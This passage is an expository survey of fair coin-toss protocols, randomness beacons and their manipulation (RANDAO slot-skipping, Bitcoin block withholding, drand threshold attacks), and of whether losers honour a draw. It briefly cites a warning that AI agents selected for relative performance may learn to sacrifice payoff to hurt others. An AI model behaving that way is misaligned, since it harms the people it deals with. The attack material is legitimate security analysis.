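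To change the result after hearing Bob's guess, Alice would need a number with the same square and the opposite symbol. Anyone who knows two such numbers can factor n. In the example, 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7, which are the prime factors of n. With a larger n, the greatest common divisor of n and the difference between the two numbers is one of the two primes. Alice can therefore cheat only if she can factor n, so Blum's commitment is binding only if factoring is hard. It is hiding no matter how much computing power Bob has. The numbers that Kalai and colleagues suggest give a commitment that is binding regardless of computing power, but hiding only if the recipient's computing power is limited.

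Bob could cheat by choosing an n for which all numbers with the same square also have the same symbol, since he could then work out Alice's symbol before guessing. Blum's protocol tests for this by having Bob send 80 squares. For each one, Alice picks a symbol at random and asks Bob for a number with that square and that symbol. If n is bad, Bob can supply only one of the two symbols for each square, so his chance of passing the test is 1 in 2⁸⁰.

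Blum assumed that even 1,000 supercomputers of the day couldn't factor a typical 160-digit n within five years. He also assumed that both parties had true random number generators and a secure way to sign messages. But coin tosses of this type don't depend on factoring in particular. Moran, Naor and Segev note in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that any one-way function is enough to build such a protocol, and that it is impossible to build one without one-way functions.

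### What AI-assisted codebreaking has changed

Blum's 160-digit numbers are no longer safe. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software and factored an 896-bit number (about 270 digits). It took ten days and the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 30 years. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November AI agents at Google DeepMind made it cheaper to attack 1024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used cryptosystem that depends on factoring being hard.

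Longer numbers may not be a lasting solution. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and withheld the methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as telling people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. If he is right, commitments based on factoring are a poor choice for a new system.

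The basic method still works, because it needs only some one-way function. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Claude has found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards, but that it would require a quantum computer and weakens them only slightly. Programs often commit instead by publishing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the value combined with a long random string. The companies don't mention hash functions in their statement.

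A coin toss is also less vulnerable to later codebreaking than a secret message. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. But a commitment only has to hold until the sender opens it, which may be a few seconds later. If Alice learns to factor n the following year, she can't change who got the car. She could, however, fool a judge if the dispute went to court, which is partly why Blum set a five-year limit on lawsuits.

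### Quitting after seeing the result

Alice still has one way to cheat. Once Bob has guessed, she knows who has won and he doesn't, so she can hang up if she has lost.

Blum's remedy was to have the parties sign their messages, so that if one stops, the other can ask a judge to enforce completion. He wanted the judge's procedure to be exact enough for a computer to carry out. Two software agents may have no such judge, and then the result depends on what Bob does when Alice disconnects. If he agrees to start again, Alice can keep disconnecting until she wins. If he tosses his own coin and accepts the result, Alice gets a second chance whenever she loses the first toss, so she wins ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of the time.

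The bias of a protocol is the most that a cheat can shift the probability of the honest party's result away from 50%. Here it is 25 percentage points. According to Moran and colleagues, Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can remove bias completely. If both parties send a message in each of r rounds, one of them can always achieve a bias of at least 1/(8r + 2). Better cryptography doesn't help, because the cheat only has to follow the protocol and choose when to stop.

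At any point in a protocol, each party has a fallback result that it would use if the other quit. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent, so if each is fair, they agree half the time. After the last of r rounds they must always agree, so in at least one round the probability that they agree must rise by an amount of the order of 1/r. A party that quits around then, when its own fallback looks bad, leaves the other with a result slightly skewed in the quitter's favour.

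More rounds therefore help, but how much depends on the protocol. If the parties run Blum's protocol many times and take the majority result, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses. For more than twenty years nobody knew whether a protocol could do better, until Moran and colleagues found one with a bias of at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant. Any protocol needs at least 125 rounds to bring the bias below a tenth of a percentage point, and theirs needs about 250.

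In the protocol's setup phase, the parties jointly select a secret round in which the coin toss will be decided, but neither learns which round it is. In each round before it, they receive unrelated random bits. From the secret round on, both receive the same final bit. If a party quits before the secret round, the other uses a bit unrelated to anything the quitter has seen, and if it quits after that round, the other already has the final bit. A party can therefore gain only by quitting in the secret round, and it can do little better than guess which round that is.

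The setup phase requires oblivious transfer, a stronger tool than a commitment. In one version, a sender transmits a random bit that reaches the receiver half the time, and the sender never learns whether it arrived. Moran and colleagues cite a result by Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo that protocols using commitments only as sealed boxes, as Blum's does, can't reduce the bias faster than 1/√r, which suggests why commitments weren't enough.

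### Making the quitter forfeit

Cleve's bound applies to bias in either direction, but bargainers worry only about bias in the other side's favour. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that whoever hangs up loses the car. Alice can then influence the result only by giving Bob the car when she might have won it. In the insist-or-yield game, a player who forfeits gets 2, the same as the loser of the toss and one point less than the winner. Neither player can gain by quitting, so a single run of Blum's protocol is enough.

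In 2018, Chung and colleagues studied this weaker kind of fairness for larger groups, in which some parties want heads and others want tails. One of their definitions requires that no coalition can raise its total payoff by departing from the protocol. Forfeiture achieves this with two parties. They proved that with three or more, no protocol can meet the definition against a coalition of everyone but one, unless all the parties except one want the same result. In 2022, Wu, Asharov and Shi showed that protocols can sometimes meet it against smaller coalitions, even majorities, and determined exactly when this is possible.

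Forfeiture also needs a reliable way to tell who quit. Moran and colleagues point out that an attacker might control the communication channel and cut it. If a message goes missing, Bob can't tell whether Alice quit or an attacker cut the channel, and under the forfeiture rule she loses the car either way.

The other party must also be willing to impose the penalty. In the insist-or-yield game, player 2 is willing to penalise player 1 because the penalty is the outcome (yield, insist), which is a Nash equilibrium and player 2's favourite. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen generalised this in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*. If two players are drawing lots among Nash equilibria and one player quits, the other switches to an equilibrium that is bad for the quitter. The threat is credible because neither player gains by departing from an equilibrium. The method works for any lottery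 over Nash equilibria, provided no other such lottery is better for both players.

Gradwohl and colleagues also had to define what a believable threat is for players with limited computing power. Game theorists usually require every player to act optimally at every point in the game, including points that are never reached. But in a cryptographic protocol, acting optimally can mean breaking the cryptography. For any message Alice sends, there is a short program that already contains the secret behind it, so acting optimally would mean running that program, even though nobody knows how to find it. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore let players act less than optimally, as long as nobody relies on a threat that a sensible player wouldn't carry out.

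### Private advice from other players

In the game of Chicken, a mediator who advises the two drivers privately can get them a better outcome than any public coin flip. A fair draw is not enough to replace the mediator, because the drivers must produce two correlated pieces of advice and each driver must see only their own.

Two agents with unlimited computing power can't replace a trusted third party by talking to each other, because both hear the whole conversation. Once it is over, anything else each agent knows comes from its own private randomness, which is independent of the other's. On average, they can therefore expect no more than a public coin would give them. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin credit this result to Imre Bárány in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*. In 1992, Bárány also showed that four participants are enough. Two play the game, and the other two help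 hide information from them during the conversation beforehand. This works without any assumption about what computers can't do.

Another option is to keep a mediator but give it a much simpler job. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, describe a machine that has no randomness of its own and makes only public announcements. Each player privately sends it a number from 1 to 4, chosen at random. It looks up the pair in a fixed table and announces the letter it finds there:

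| | Player 2 sends 1 | Player 2 sends 2 | Player 2 sends 3 | Player 2 sends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sends 1** | a | a | a | b |
| **Player 1 sends 2** | a | a | b | a |
| **Player 1 sends 3** | a | b | b | b |
| **Player 1 sends 4** | b | a | b | b |

In Chicken, if the machine announces "a", players who sent 1 or 2 chicken out and players who sent 3 or 4 dare. If it announces "b", they do the opposite. Suppose player 1 sent 1 and the machine announces "a". Player 1 chickens out, and knows that player 2 sent 1, 2 or 3. Player 2 also chickens out after sending 1 or 2, but dares after sending 3. Across all sixteen pairs of numbers, both players chicken out half the time, each dares alone a quarter of the time, and they never crash. This is the device that gives each of them 5.25, the best available in Chicken.

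Neither driver can shift these odds by choosing a number differently, because every row and every column of the table contains the same mix of outcomes. Lehrer and Sorin proved that a machine of this sort can reproduce any correlation device whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. The players don't have to trust the machine to be random, and anyone who later learns the two numbers can check its announcement. But the players must trust it to keep the numbers secret until they have acted.

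### Private advice from a two-party protocol

Dodis and colleagues removed the mediator by assuming that the players' computing power is limited. Messages can then contain information that the player receiving them can't extract. They proved that if secure two-party protocols exist, two players can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages before they act. Neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating.

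The protocol starts from a list of action pairs that both players know. For the Chicken device that gives each driver an average payoff of 5, the pairs are (chicken, chicken), (chicken, dare) and (dare, chicken). If some outcomes should be more likely than others, the list repeats them. The players must choose a pair at random so that each learns only their own action. One player acts as the Preparer and the other as the Chooser.

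The encryption needs a special property. Anyone must be able to turn an encrypted message into a fresh encryption of the same message, one that looks completely different, without knowing the key or the message. It must also be possible to add a number to the hidden message in the same way. If both players follow the rules, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The Preparer shuffles the list, encrypts both halves of every line and sends the result to the Chooser.
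2. The Chooser picks a line at random and re-encrypts the Preparer's half so that it is unrecognisable. The Chooser adds a secret random number to the other half and sends both halves back.
3. The Preparer decrypts the first half, which is the Preparer's advice. The second decrypts to a meaningless number, because of what the Chooser added, and the Preparer returns it.
4. The Chooser subtracts the secret number and is left with the Chooser's own advice.

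The Preparer knows the order of the shuffled list but not which line the Chooser picked, and the Chooser knows which line it picked but not what the line contained. So each learns nothing about the other's advice beyond what its own advice implies.

A dishonest player could exploit this version. The Preparer might encrypt a list on which every line tells the Chooser to chicken. The Chooser might ignore the list and send back an encryption of "chicken" as the Preparer's advice. Dodis and colleagues therefore have each player prove that they followed the instructions, using proofs designed to reveal nothing useful about that player's secrets. They also simplify the last two steps. The Preparer reveals the Chooser's half of every line, in shuffled order, along with the random numbers used to encrypt it, and the Chooser checks the line picked earlier. In Chicken, the Chooser sees "chicken" twice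 and "dare" once. A Chooser whose own line says "chicken" can't tell which of the two "chicken" lines it is, so it doesn't know what the Preparer will do. The exchange takes five messages.

Private advice requires stronger cryptography than a public coin does. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, showed that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for players to reach every average of Nash payoffs by talking. To reach every correlated equilibrium, players need oblivious transfer. In a version of Chicken where each driver is privately told "dare" or "chicken", only a driver who hears "dare" knows what the other has heard. Each driver therefore learns the other's advice only some of the time, and Hubáček and colleagues used this to build oblivious transfer from any protocol that gives the drivers such advice.

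The encryption schemes that Dodis and colleagues give as examples all rely on the difficulty of factoring or of a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which is also the basis of elliptic-curve cryptography. Prince's warning therefore applies to those schemes too, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any secure method. As with a coin toss, the advice has to stay secret only until both players have acted.

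### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, one player learns their advice first and can quit if they don't like it. The other player then holds the quitter to the lowest payoff that can be forced on them. In Chicken, this means daring, which leaves the quitter with at most 2. Since a driver who hears "chicken" expects 4, quitting is a mistake. Dodis and colleagues proved that in any correlated equilibrium, no advice is worth less to a player than that forced minimum.

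The threat to dare is believable, because a driver who expects the other to chicken wants to dare anyway. In other games, punishing the quitter also hurts the punisher, so a player who has already quit might reasonably expect to be let off. Game theorists call this an empty threat. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged the problem and stated that players could avoid it for every "interesting" correlated-equilibrium payoff. Hubáček and colleagues later showed that in some games it is unavoidable. Here is a small game of the type they constructed:

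| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C | Player 2: Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: C** | 7, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: Safe** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (Safe, Safe), which gives each player a payoff of 6. A mediator can give both players more by recommending (A, A), (A, B) and (B, B) with probability 5/18 each, and (B, C), (C, A) and (C, C) with probability 1/18 each. These recommendations form a correlated equilibrium that gives player 1 about 6.17 and player 2 about 6.39.

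But a player who hears "C" expects only 5.5. With a mediator, that player has no better option, because switching to Safe while the other follows the advice yields 5. Without a mediator, the player can quit the protocol. The other player could threaten to respond with C, which would hold the quitter to 5. But if the quitter plays Safe, the other player gets 5 from C and 6 from Safe. The quitter can therefore expect both of them to play Safe, which yields 6 instead of 5.5.

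Hubáček and colleagues proved that players can obtain a correlated equilibrium by talking, without relying on empty threats, only if every piece of advice is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition. In the game above, the only correlated equilibrium that meets it is (Safe, Safe). Players who can't rely on empty threats therefore gain nothing from the protocol in that game, although a mediator would make both better off.

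One might try to fix this by making sure that neither player can gain by quitting. Player 1 could learn their advice first and face a believable punishment for stopping, or both players could learn their advice gradually over many rounds, which is how Moran and colleagues extended their protocol to private advice. But even a player who learns their advice last can still reveal it. On hearing "C", player 2 can send player 1 a record of everything player 2 has seen and done. Player 1 now knows player 2's advice, so neither has any reason to act on it, and they are back to (Safe, Safe). The protocol can't prevent this, because it has already finished. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether there are realistic conditions under which players couldn't reveal their advice like this.

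## Who could rig the source of randomness?

Two agents can avoid most of this cryptography by using a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values at regular times. Hubáček and Yeo suggest using one to make the draw in their smart-contract scheme. The agents then exchange no secrets, and neither can spoil the draw by disconnecting. But they have to trust whoever produces the values, who could see them early or tamper with them to help one agent.

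### A single operator

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a beacon since 2013. It publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a time stamp and a digital signature. Each output, or pulse, includes a hash of the one before it, so even NIST can't change an old value without leaving evidence.

This protects only past values. In *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019) set out the rules for the beacon's current version and acknowledge that outsiders can't check all of them. For example, the operator must combine at least two random number generators, in case someone has compromised one, and must keep the beacon's clock accurate. A dishonest operator, or an intruder, could learn a value before its release and pass it to one of the agents. They could also generate several values and publish the one they preferred. Fixing a fair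 coin toss this way would take two tries on average.

The rules for randomness beacons make rigging harder. The operator can occasionally add an unpredictable outside value to the pulses, so that nobody can calculate them far ahead. Users can also combine several beacons. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the operator reveals in the next pulse, so all the operators have to choose their values before they see one another's. The combined result is a jointly controlled lottery among the operators, and one honest operator is enough to make it random. However, users have to abandon the attempt if any value is missing, so an operator who saw the others' values first could cancel an unwelcome draw by publishing nothing.

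Even if the operator is honest, one of the agents can cheat by choosing which draw counts. If an agent can decide afterwards which of ten pulses the two of them meant, it loses a fair toss only when all ten go against it, which happens once in 1,024 times. Kelsey and colleagues therefore tell users to specify in advance the beacon, the exact pulse, the program that turns the pulse into a decision, and what happens if the pulse never appears. Users publish this statement, or a hash of it, before the draw. If they can't, they should use the pulse at noon Universal Time, preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody can suspect them of trying many pulses until one suited them.

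Publishing only the hash also keeps the rule from the operator, who then can't tell which values would favour which agent. But either agent could reveal the rule to the operator.

### A group of operators

The beacon drand, which the League of Entropy developed in 2019, divides the job of generating random values among many computers. During setup, each computer receives a share of a private key. In each round, the computers use their shares to produce partial signatures, and any group larger than a set threshold can combine these into the round's random value. The threshold must be more than half of the computers. Each round has only one valid result, so the operators can't try several and pick one.

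According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls too few computers to reach the threshold learns nothing about future values. One who controls enough can calculate every future value but can't change any of them.

An agent that can predict the draw can gain as much as one that can change it. If it knows the next thousand values, it can propose a round that it will win, or offer to call heads when heads is coming. The agents are safe from this only if the one that picks the round or the side cannot know the values in advance.

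An attacker can also gain a temporary advantage without controlling a majority of the computers. If the attacker knocks about half of them offline, the rest may be one share short of completing the random value. They send their partial signatures to the attacker, who can add the missing share and decide when to release the result. An agent that learned the result this way could withdraw from the deal before the other agent knew who had won.

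The operators can regularly replace their shares with new ones, which makes stolen shares useless, so an attacker has to steal enough of them between two replacements. But the underlying key stays the same, and its signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, so Prince's warning applies here too. If a weakness in that cryptography let someone work out drand's private key from its public one, they could predict every draw without corrupting any operators. Unlike the commitment in a coin toss, drand's key has to stay secure for as long as people use the network.

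### Bitcoin blocks

Agents that don't want to rely on named operators can take their random number from a blockchain, which anyone can help to run. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions. A block is valid only if its hash is below a certain target, so miners have to try enormous numbers of variations to find a valid one. One of them succeeds about every ten minutes. Nobody can predict the hash, so two agents could agree to toss a coin by extracting one bit from a future block.

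A miner who finds a valid block with the wrong bit can discard it and keep trying, but gives up the block's reward in bitcoins. Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder estimated in 2015 what it would cost to rig a draw this way, assuming that the attacker could pay every miner to discard unwelcome blocks. For a fair coin toss, the attacker has to discard one block on average, so the expected cost is one block reward. The attacker's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, so cheating pays only if the prize is worth more than two block rewards. They concluded that the method was secure enough to use.

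Pierrot and Wesolowski (2017), in *Malleability of the blockchain’s entropy*, disagreed, arguing that an attacker doesn't need every miner's help. If an attacker has a share α of the total mining power and throws away its own unwelcome blocks, it wins a fair toss with probability

½ ÷ (1 − α/2).

With a quarter of the mining power, this is 4/7, or about 57%. The attacker discards only one-seventh of a block on average, which cost about $7,600 at 2017 prices. A quarter was a realistic share, since the four largest groups of miners each had between 13% and 27%.

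Miners can also replace a block already in the chain by secretly building a longer branch that leaves it out, so users often wait for about six more blocks before treating a block as final. Pierrot and Wesolowski found that an attacker with a quarter of the mining power could raise its chance of winning to about 60%, at an expected cost of about $53,000. With a day to prepare, the attacker could raise that chance to 74%.

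The $7,600 attack breaks even at the same prize as the attack that Bonneau and colleagues considered. It costs a seventh of a block reward and adds a fourteenth to the chance of winning, so it pays if the prize is worth more than two block rewards, which was about $106,000 in 2017. A larger share of the mining power makes the attack succeed more often but doesn't change this break-even prize. Two agents dividing a small prize therefore have little to fear, unless many other bargains depend on the same block. The reward also halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years, so rigging a draw gets cheaper unless the price of bitcoin rises enough to compensate.

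### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, chooses who adds each block by lottery, so it must produce its own random numbers. It divides time into 12-second slots and groups them into epochs of 32. The lottery assigns each slot to one participant, whose chance of selection is proportional to their stake, the money they have deposited. This participant, called the proposer, signs the epoch number and includes the signature in the block. The software hashes the signature and mixes the result into a running value called RANDAO.

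Each proposer has only one valid signature for the epoch, so it can't keep trying new inputs as a Bitcoin miner can. But it can skip its slot, which leaves the running value unchanged. Whoever has the last slot of an epoch can therefore choose between two final values, and whoever has the last k slots can choose among 2ᵏ.

Suppose two agents toss a fair coin by using the value at the end of an epoch. An attacker with the last slot can choose between two values, so it wins 75% of the time and loses only if both are bad. With the last two slots it wins 94% of the time, and with the last three, 99.6%. An attacker with a quarter of the stake has the last slot a quarter of the time. Over many epochs it would win about 57.5% of tosses, almost exactly what a Bitcoin miner could achieve with the same share of mining power.

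Most published estimates concern block rewards rather than bargaining outcomes. RANDAO decides who proposes later blocks, so an attacker can manipulate it to win more slots and their rewards. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, calculate that someone with 10% of the stake can propose at most 10.19% of the blocks by skipping slots strategically. With 30% of the stake, the maximum is about 31.5%, a relative gain of about 5%. Manipulation is more attractive if MEV, the profit that proposers can make by choosing and ordering the transactions in their blocks, depends on having several blocks in a row. In an illustrative model with a large bonus for five consecutive blocks, the attacker with 30% gains roughly 10%.

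A more aggressive attacker can also remove other people's blocks. In *Forking the RANDAO*, Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who has the second-last slot of one epoch and the first slot of the next, while an honest proposer has the slot in between. The attacker builds a block in secret and later releases it with a second one. An attacker with at least 20% of the stake has enough votes to make the network accept this pair and drop the honest block. An attacker with 30% of the stake who combines this method with skipping slots raises their share of blocks to 32.8%.

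The danger is greater if the attacker cares about one particular result. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) simulates an attacker who spends several epochs preparing to win a single valuable slot. In the simulation, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time with 28% of the stake, about the share of the largest staking pool, and 99.5% of the time with 33%. The pool would have an average of 24 final values to choose from. An attacker choosing among 24 values would lose a fair coin toss about once in 17 million times.

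Nagy and colleagues looked for manipulation in Ethereum's records from September 2022 to October 2024. Lido, the largest pool, had 47,694 opportunities to influence RANDAO by skipping slots. On 12,883 occasions, it published all its blocks even though skipping at least one would have won it more slots later. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any large pool was manipulating the draw. They tested for pools that systematically won extra slots, so they would probably have missed someone who rigged a few draws for a prize outside Ethereum. Tapolcai and colleagues also warn that a few missed slots are easy to mistake for network trouble.

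Alpturer and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to lengthen epochs, which reduces the gains from manipulation. The other is for Ethereum to fine proposers who miss any of the last eight slots, with higher fines for later slots and repeated misses. They show that a large enough fine makes honesty the best strategy for someone interested in block rewards. The fine would have to be higher to deter someone with more to gain elsewhere.

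### Making the calculation slow

Withholding a contribution helps an attacker only if the attacker can tell in time what the result would be without it. A verifiable delay function keeps the attacker from finding out in time. It is a calculation that takes a long time even on many computers at once, because each step needs the output of the one before. Once somebody has finished it, anyone can check the answer quickly.

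a16z crypto's *Public randomness and randomness beacons* describes how to use one for a draw. Each participant openly publishes a random contribution. After the deadline, somebody combines the contributions and runs them through the delay function. If contributions close after a minute and the calculation takes an hour, the last participant can see everyone else's number but has no time to work out which number to add, or whether adding nothing would be better. Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed this scheme in 2015, under the name UNICORN, and the blockchain Chia uses a version of it.

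The participants don't need commitments, so nobody can see the result and then refuse to reveal a committed value. But they must be sure that no one has hardware fast enough to finish the computation before the deadline.

A delay is also less effective if an attacker can guess the likely inputs. *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker* (Landis and Bonneau, 2025) considers draws based on stock prices. Passive observers can't predict the exact prices, but a trader can influence them. To rig a draw that uses a delay function, the trader has to calculate the results for several possible prices beforehand, then buy or sell enough to push the market to a price that gives a favourable result.

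### Certified quantum randomness

A delay function prevents people from steering a draw, but it can't show that a beacon's generator is random. Statistical tests can't either, because a list of numbers somebody prepared years ago can pass them all. The Bell test, which comes from quantum physics, is a stronger check.

One version is a game for two devices that are too far apart to signal to each other in time. Each receives a random bit and answers with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. Devices that follow a plan made in advance can win at most 75% of the time, even if they share a list of random numbers. Devices that share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time. A pair that keeps winning well over 75% of the time can't be reading all its answers from a prepared list.

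NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* explains that a Bell test can assure the people running the experiment that nobody has manipulated the numbers, but everyone else has to trust their account. In principle, a quantum computer can produce randomness that outsiders can certify for themselves. An outsider sends it freshly chosen quantum circuits and requires samples of their output sooner than an ordinary computer could fake them. NIST has studied how to estimate the amount of randomness in such an experiment when the operator may be dishonest. The University of Colorado runs a public beacon, CURBy, that uses quantum and classical sources and is linked to a network of blockchains.

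Even with certified randomness, two bargaining agents would still need some of the other precautions. Certification can show that nobody chose a number in advance, but an operator could still read the number before publishing it and tip off one of the agents. Certification also can't stop an agent from choosing afterwards which draw counts.

### Agents that can read each other's code

All these methods rely on an event that both agents can observe and neither can predict. Some artificial agents might not have one. For example, two programs that can't communicate might know each other's source code and decide what to do by simulating each other in detail. They may want to toss a coin for something they can't split, but each can predict everything the other might use as a coin.

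Two agents could each leave part of the other's code unread while they agree on a rule, and then generate a random bit from the unread parts. This fails if someone who had already read all of the first agent's code designed the second agent so that the bit would come out a particular way. The bit would then be rigged even if the second agent kept its promise not to read the first agent's code.

Another proposal uses computable numbers, such as π and √2, whose digits a program can work out to any length. It has four steps:

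1. Each agent chooses a number and a position in its decimal expansion, without any idea which digit is there.
2. Each agent calculates its own digit. It also uses the other's code to find out which digit the other agent chose, and calculates that too.
3. They add the two digits. If the sum is even, the first agent gets the item, and if it is odd, the second does.
4. Before acting on the result, each agent checks the other's code to confirm that the other really had no expectation about its digit when it chose.

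If the first agent chooses the tenth decimal place of π, which is 5, and the second chooses the tenth decimal place of √2, which is 3, the sum is 8 and the first agent wins. Real agents would pick positions much further along. An agent that knows more digits has no advantage, since it must choose one that it doesn't know. The last step is the hardest, and in practice at least one agent probably couldn't carry it out.

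Even a perfect check of the code would miss one way of cheating. The second agent's maker could have run the whole interaction in advance, seen who won, and kept changing the agent slightly until it did. About half of all versions would win, so the maker would need two attempts on average. The finished agent would pass inspection because it does choose its digit without knowing its value, and its code would contain no record of the discarded versions. A Bitcoin miner can rig a draw by the same method, but loses a reward for each discarded block, while discarding a program costs almost nothing.

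The sum of the digits is no longer a fair jointly controlled lottery if one maker reads the other program before finishing their own. Each program's code determines its number, so that maker has seen the other side's choice. The makers could instead have used an unpredictable event they watched after both programs were complete, but the puzzle rules such events out.

One reply is that the objection changes the puzzle by treating the two agents as representatives of makers with interests of their own. In that case the first agent has a bigger worry, because the second agent's maker might ignore the result. It is also unclear how two agents with no communication or causal contact would come to know each other's code, and the answer would affect what a maker could do beforehand. Neither point gives the agents a way to detect discarded versions. It is still an open question whether they could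 produce a bit that no maker could have fixed in advance.

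## Why would the loser of the draw honour it?

A fair draw decides who should get the prize, but the loser still has to let the winner have it. In some games the loser has nothing to gain by rejecting the result. In others the loser could still fight for the prize or take it, so the players need some way to make the result binding.

### Draws that enforce themselves

The loser of the toss in the insist-or-yield game has no reason to break the deal, and the same is true of every draw whose possible results are all Nash equilibria. Hubáček and Yeo give the example of two voters who have different favourite candidates but strongly prefer either favourite to everyone else on the ballot. The voters agree in advance which candidate each value of a public random bit selects, then vote accordingly without further contact. The one whose favourite loses the draw would gain nothing by voting for that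 candidate without the other voter.

This assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about. People playing for money may also resent losing. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, imagine a traffic light next to a foul-smelling chemical plant. The driver who gets the red light has to wait in the smell and, if it is bad enough, may be tempted to run the light.

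One experiment used six games similar to insist-or-yield. If the two players coordinated, one got M and the other got a smaller amount, n. If they didn't, both got nothing. A computer drew lots and told each player what to do. Players favoured by the draw nearly always complied. The others disobeyed more often when the gap between M and n was wider, and when n was smaller, since they then had less to lose.

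Anbarcı and colleagues explain this with a model in which players dislike being behind, so each subtracts α points for every point by which the other player is ahead. A loser who complies values the outcome at n − α(M − n), while disobeying leaves both players with 0. The loser therefore disobeys if α is greater than n/(M − n). This threshold is only 1/12 when the prizes are 13 and 1, but 7/6 when they are 13 and 7. In the insist-or-yield game it would be 2, so only a loser who strongly resented being behind would disobey.

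Losers sometimes comply more than winners. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices in a Game of Chicken* (2024), Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues had 48 people play 20 rounds of Chicken with changing partners, while a public lottery picked who should dare. A player who dared alone got 17 points and the other got 11. If both chickened they got 14 each, and if both dared they got 2 each. Players complied 88% of the time when told to chicken, but only 69% when told to dare. A player told to chicken could expect to lose 9 points by daring, while one told to dare could expect to lose only 3 by chickening. Bone and colleagues suggest that some winners may also have been trying for the equal outcome of 14 each.

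Artificial agents might not resent losing, but some could learn to. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, warns that if developers select agents for how well they do relative to their opponents, the agents may come to sacrifice some of their own payoff to hurt others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.)

### When the loser can still fight

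Clifton also describes two countries fighting over a holy site that they can't divide. They might prefer to let a lottery decide who gets it. But once they have drawn lots, the loser has no reason to concede rather than fight, unless it has committed itself to honouring the result.

This example builds on a debate in political science about why states go to war. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates this with two states that dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

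If the states can't split the prize, one of them must get nothing and would rather fight. Fearon accepted that indivisible prizes could in principle explain some wars, but he doubted that they often do. States can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts without a war between families. Politics can rule such solutions out. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate.

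Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility doesn't explain war even in principle. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the value of a prize worth 1. War gives A an expected payoff of p(1 − d) and B (1 − p)(1 − d). A lottery with the same odds gives them p and 1 − p, which is better for both. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, war yields 0.48 and 0.32, and the lottery yields 0.6 and 0.4. Even a state that enjoys gambling should prefer the lottery, because it is the same gamble without the destruction.

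There is always a peaceful agreement that both states prefer to war, but they may not keep it. The loser of the draw gets 0 by honouring the result, whereas fighting gives it an expected 0.48 if it is A or 0.32 if it is B. Either loser would therefore go to war, and since both states can foresee this, the lottery doesn't prevent war. The lottery is individually rational ex ante but not ex post. Powell compares it to arbitration, which is cheaper than a trial but pointless if the losing party can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

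A loser will honour the draw voluntarily if doing so is worth at least as much as fighting. In Fearon's example, this would be true if a war cost each side more than $50, because a 50% chance of winning $100 would not be worth the expense. The Mafia families presumably had another reason, since a family that defied one lottery was unlikely to get a share of later contracts.

Honouring the result is harder when the prize is a source of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel and Syria fought over in 1967. A state that gives up such a place has to worry that the winner will use it to demand more. In a related model, Powell considers two patient states that bargain repeatedly over territory. One state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ, and war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. The other state attacks before the rise if Δ(1 − d) is greater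 than d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

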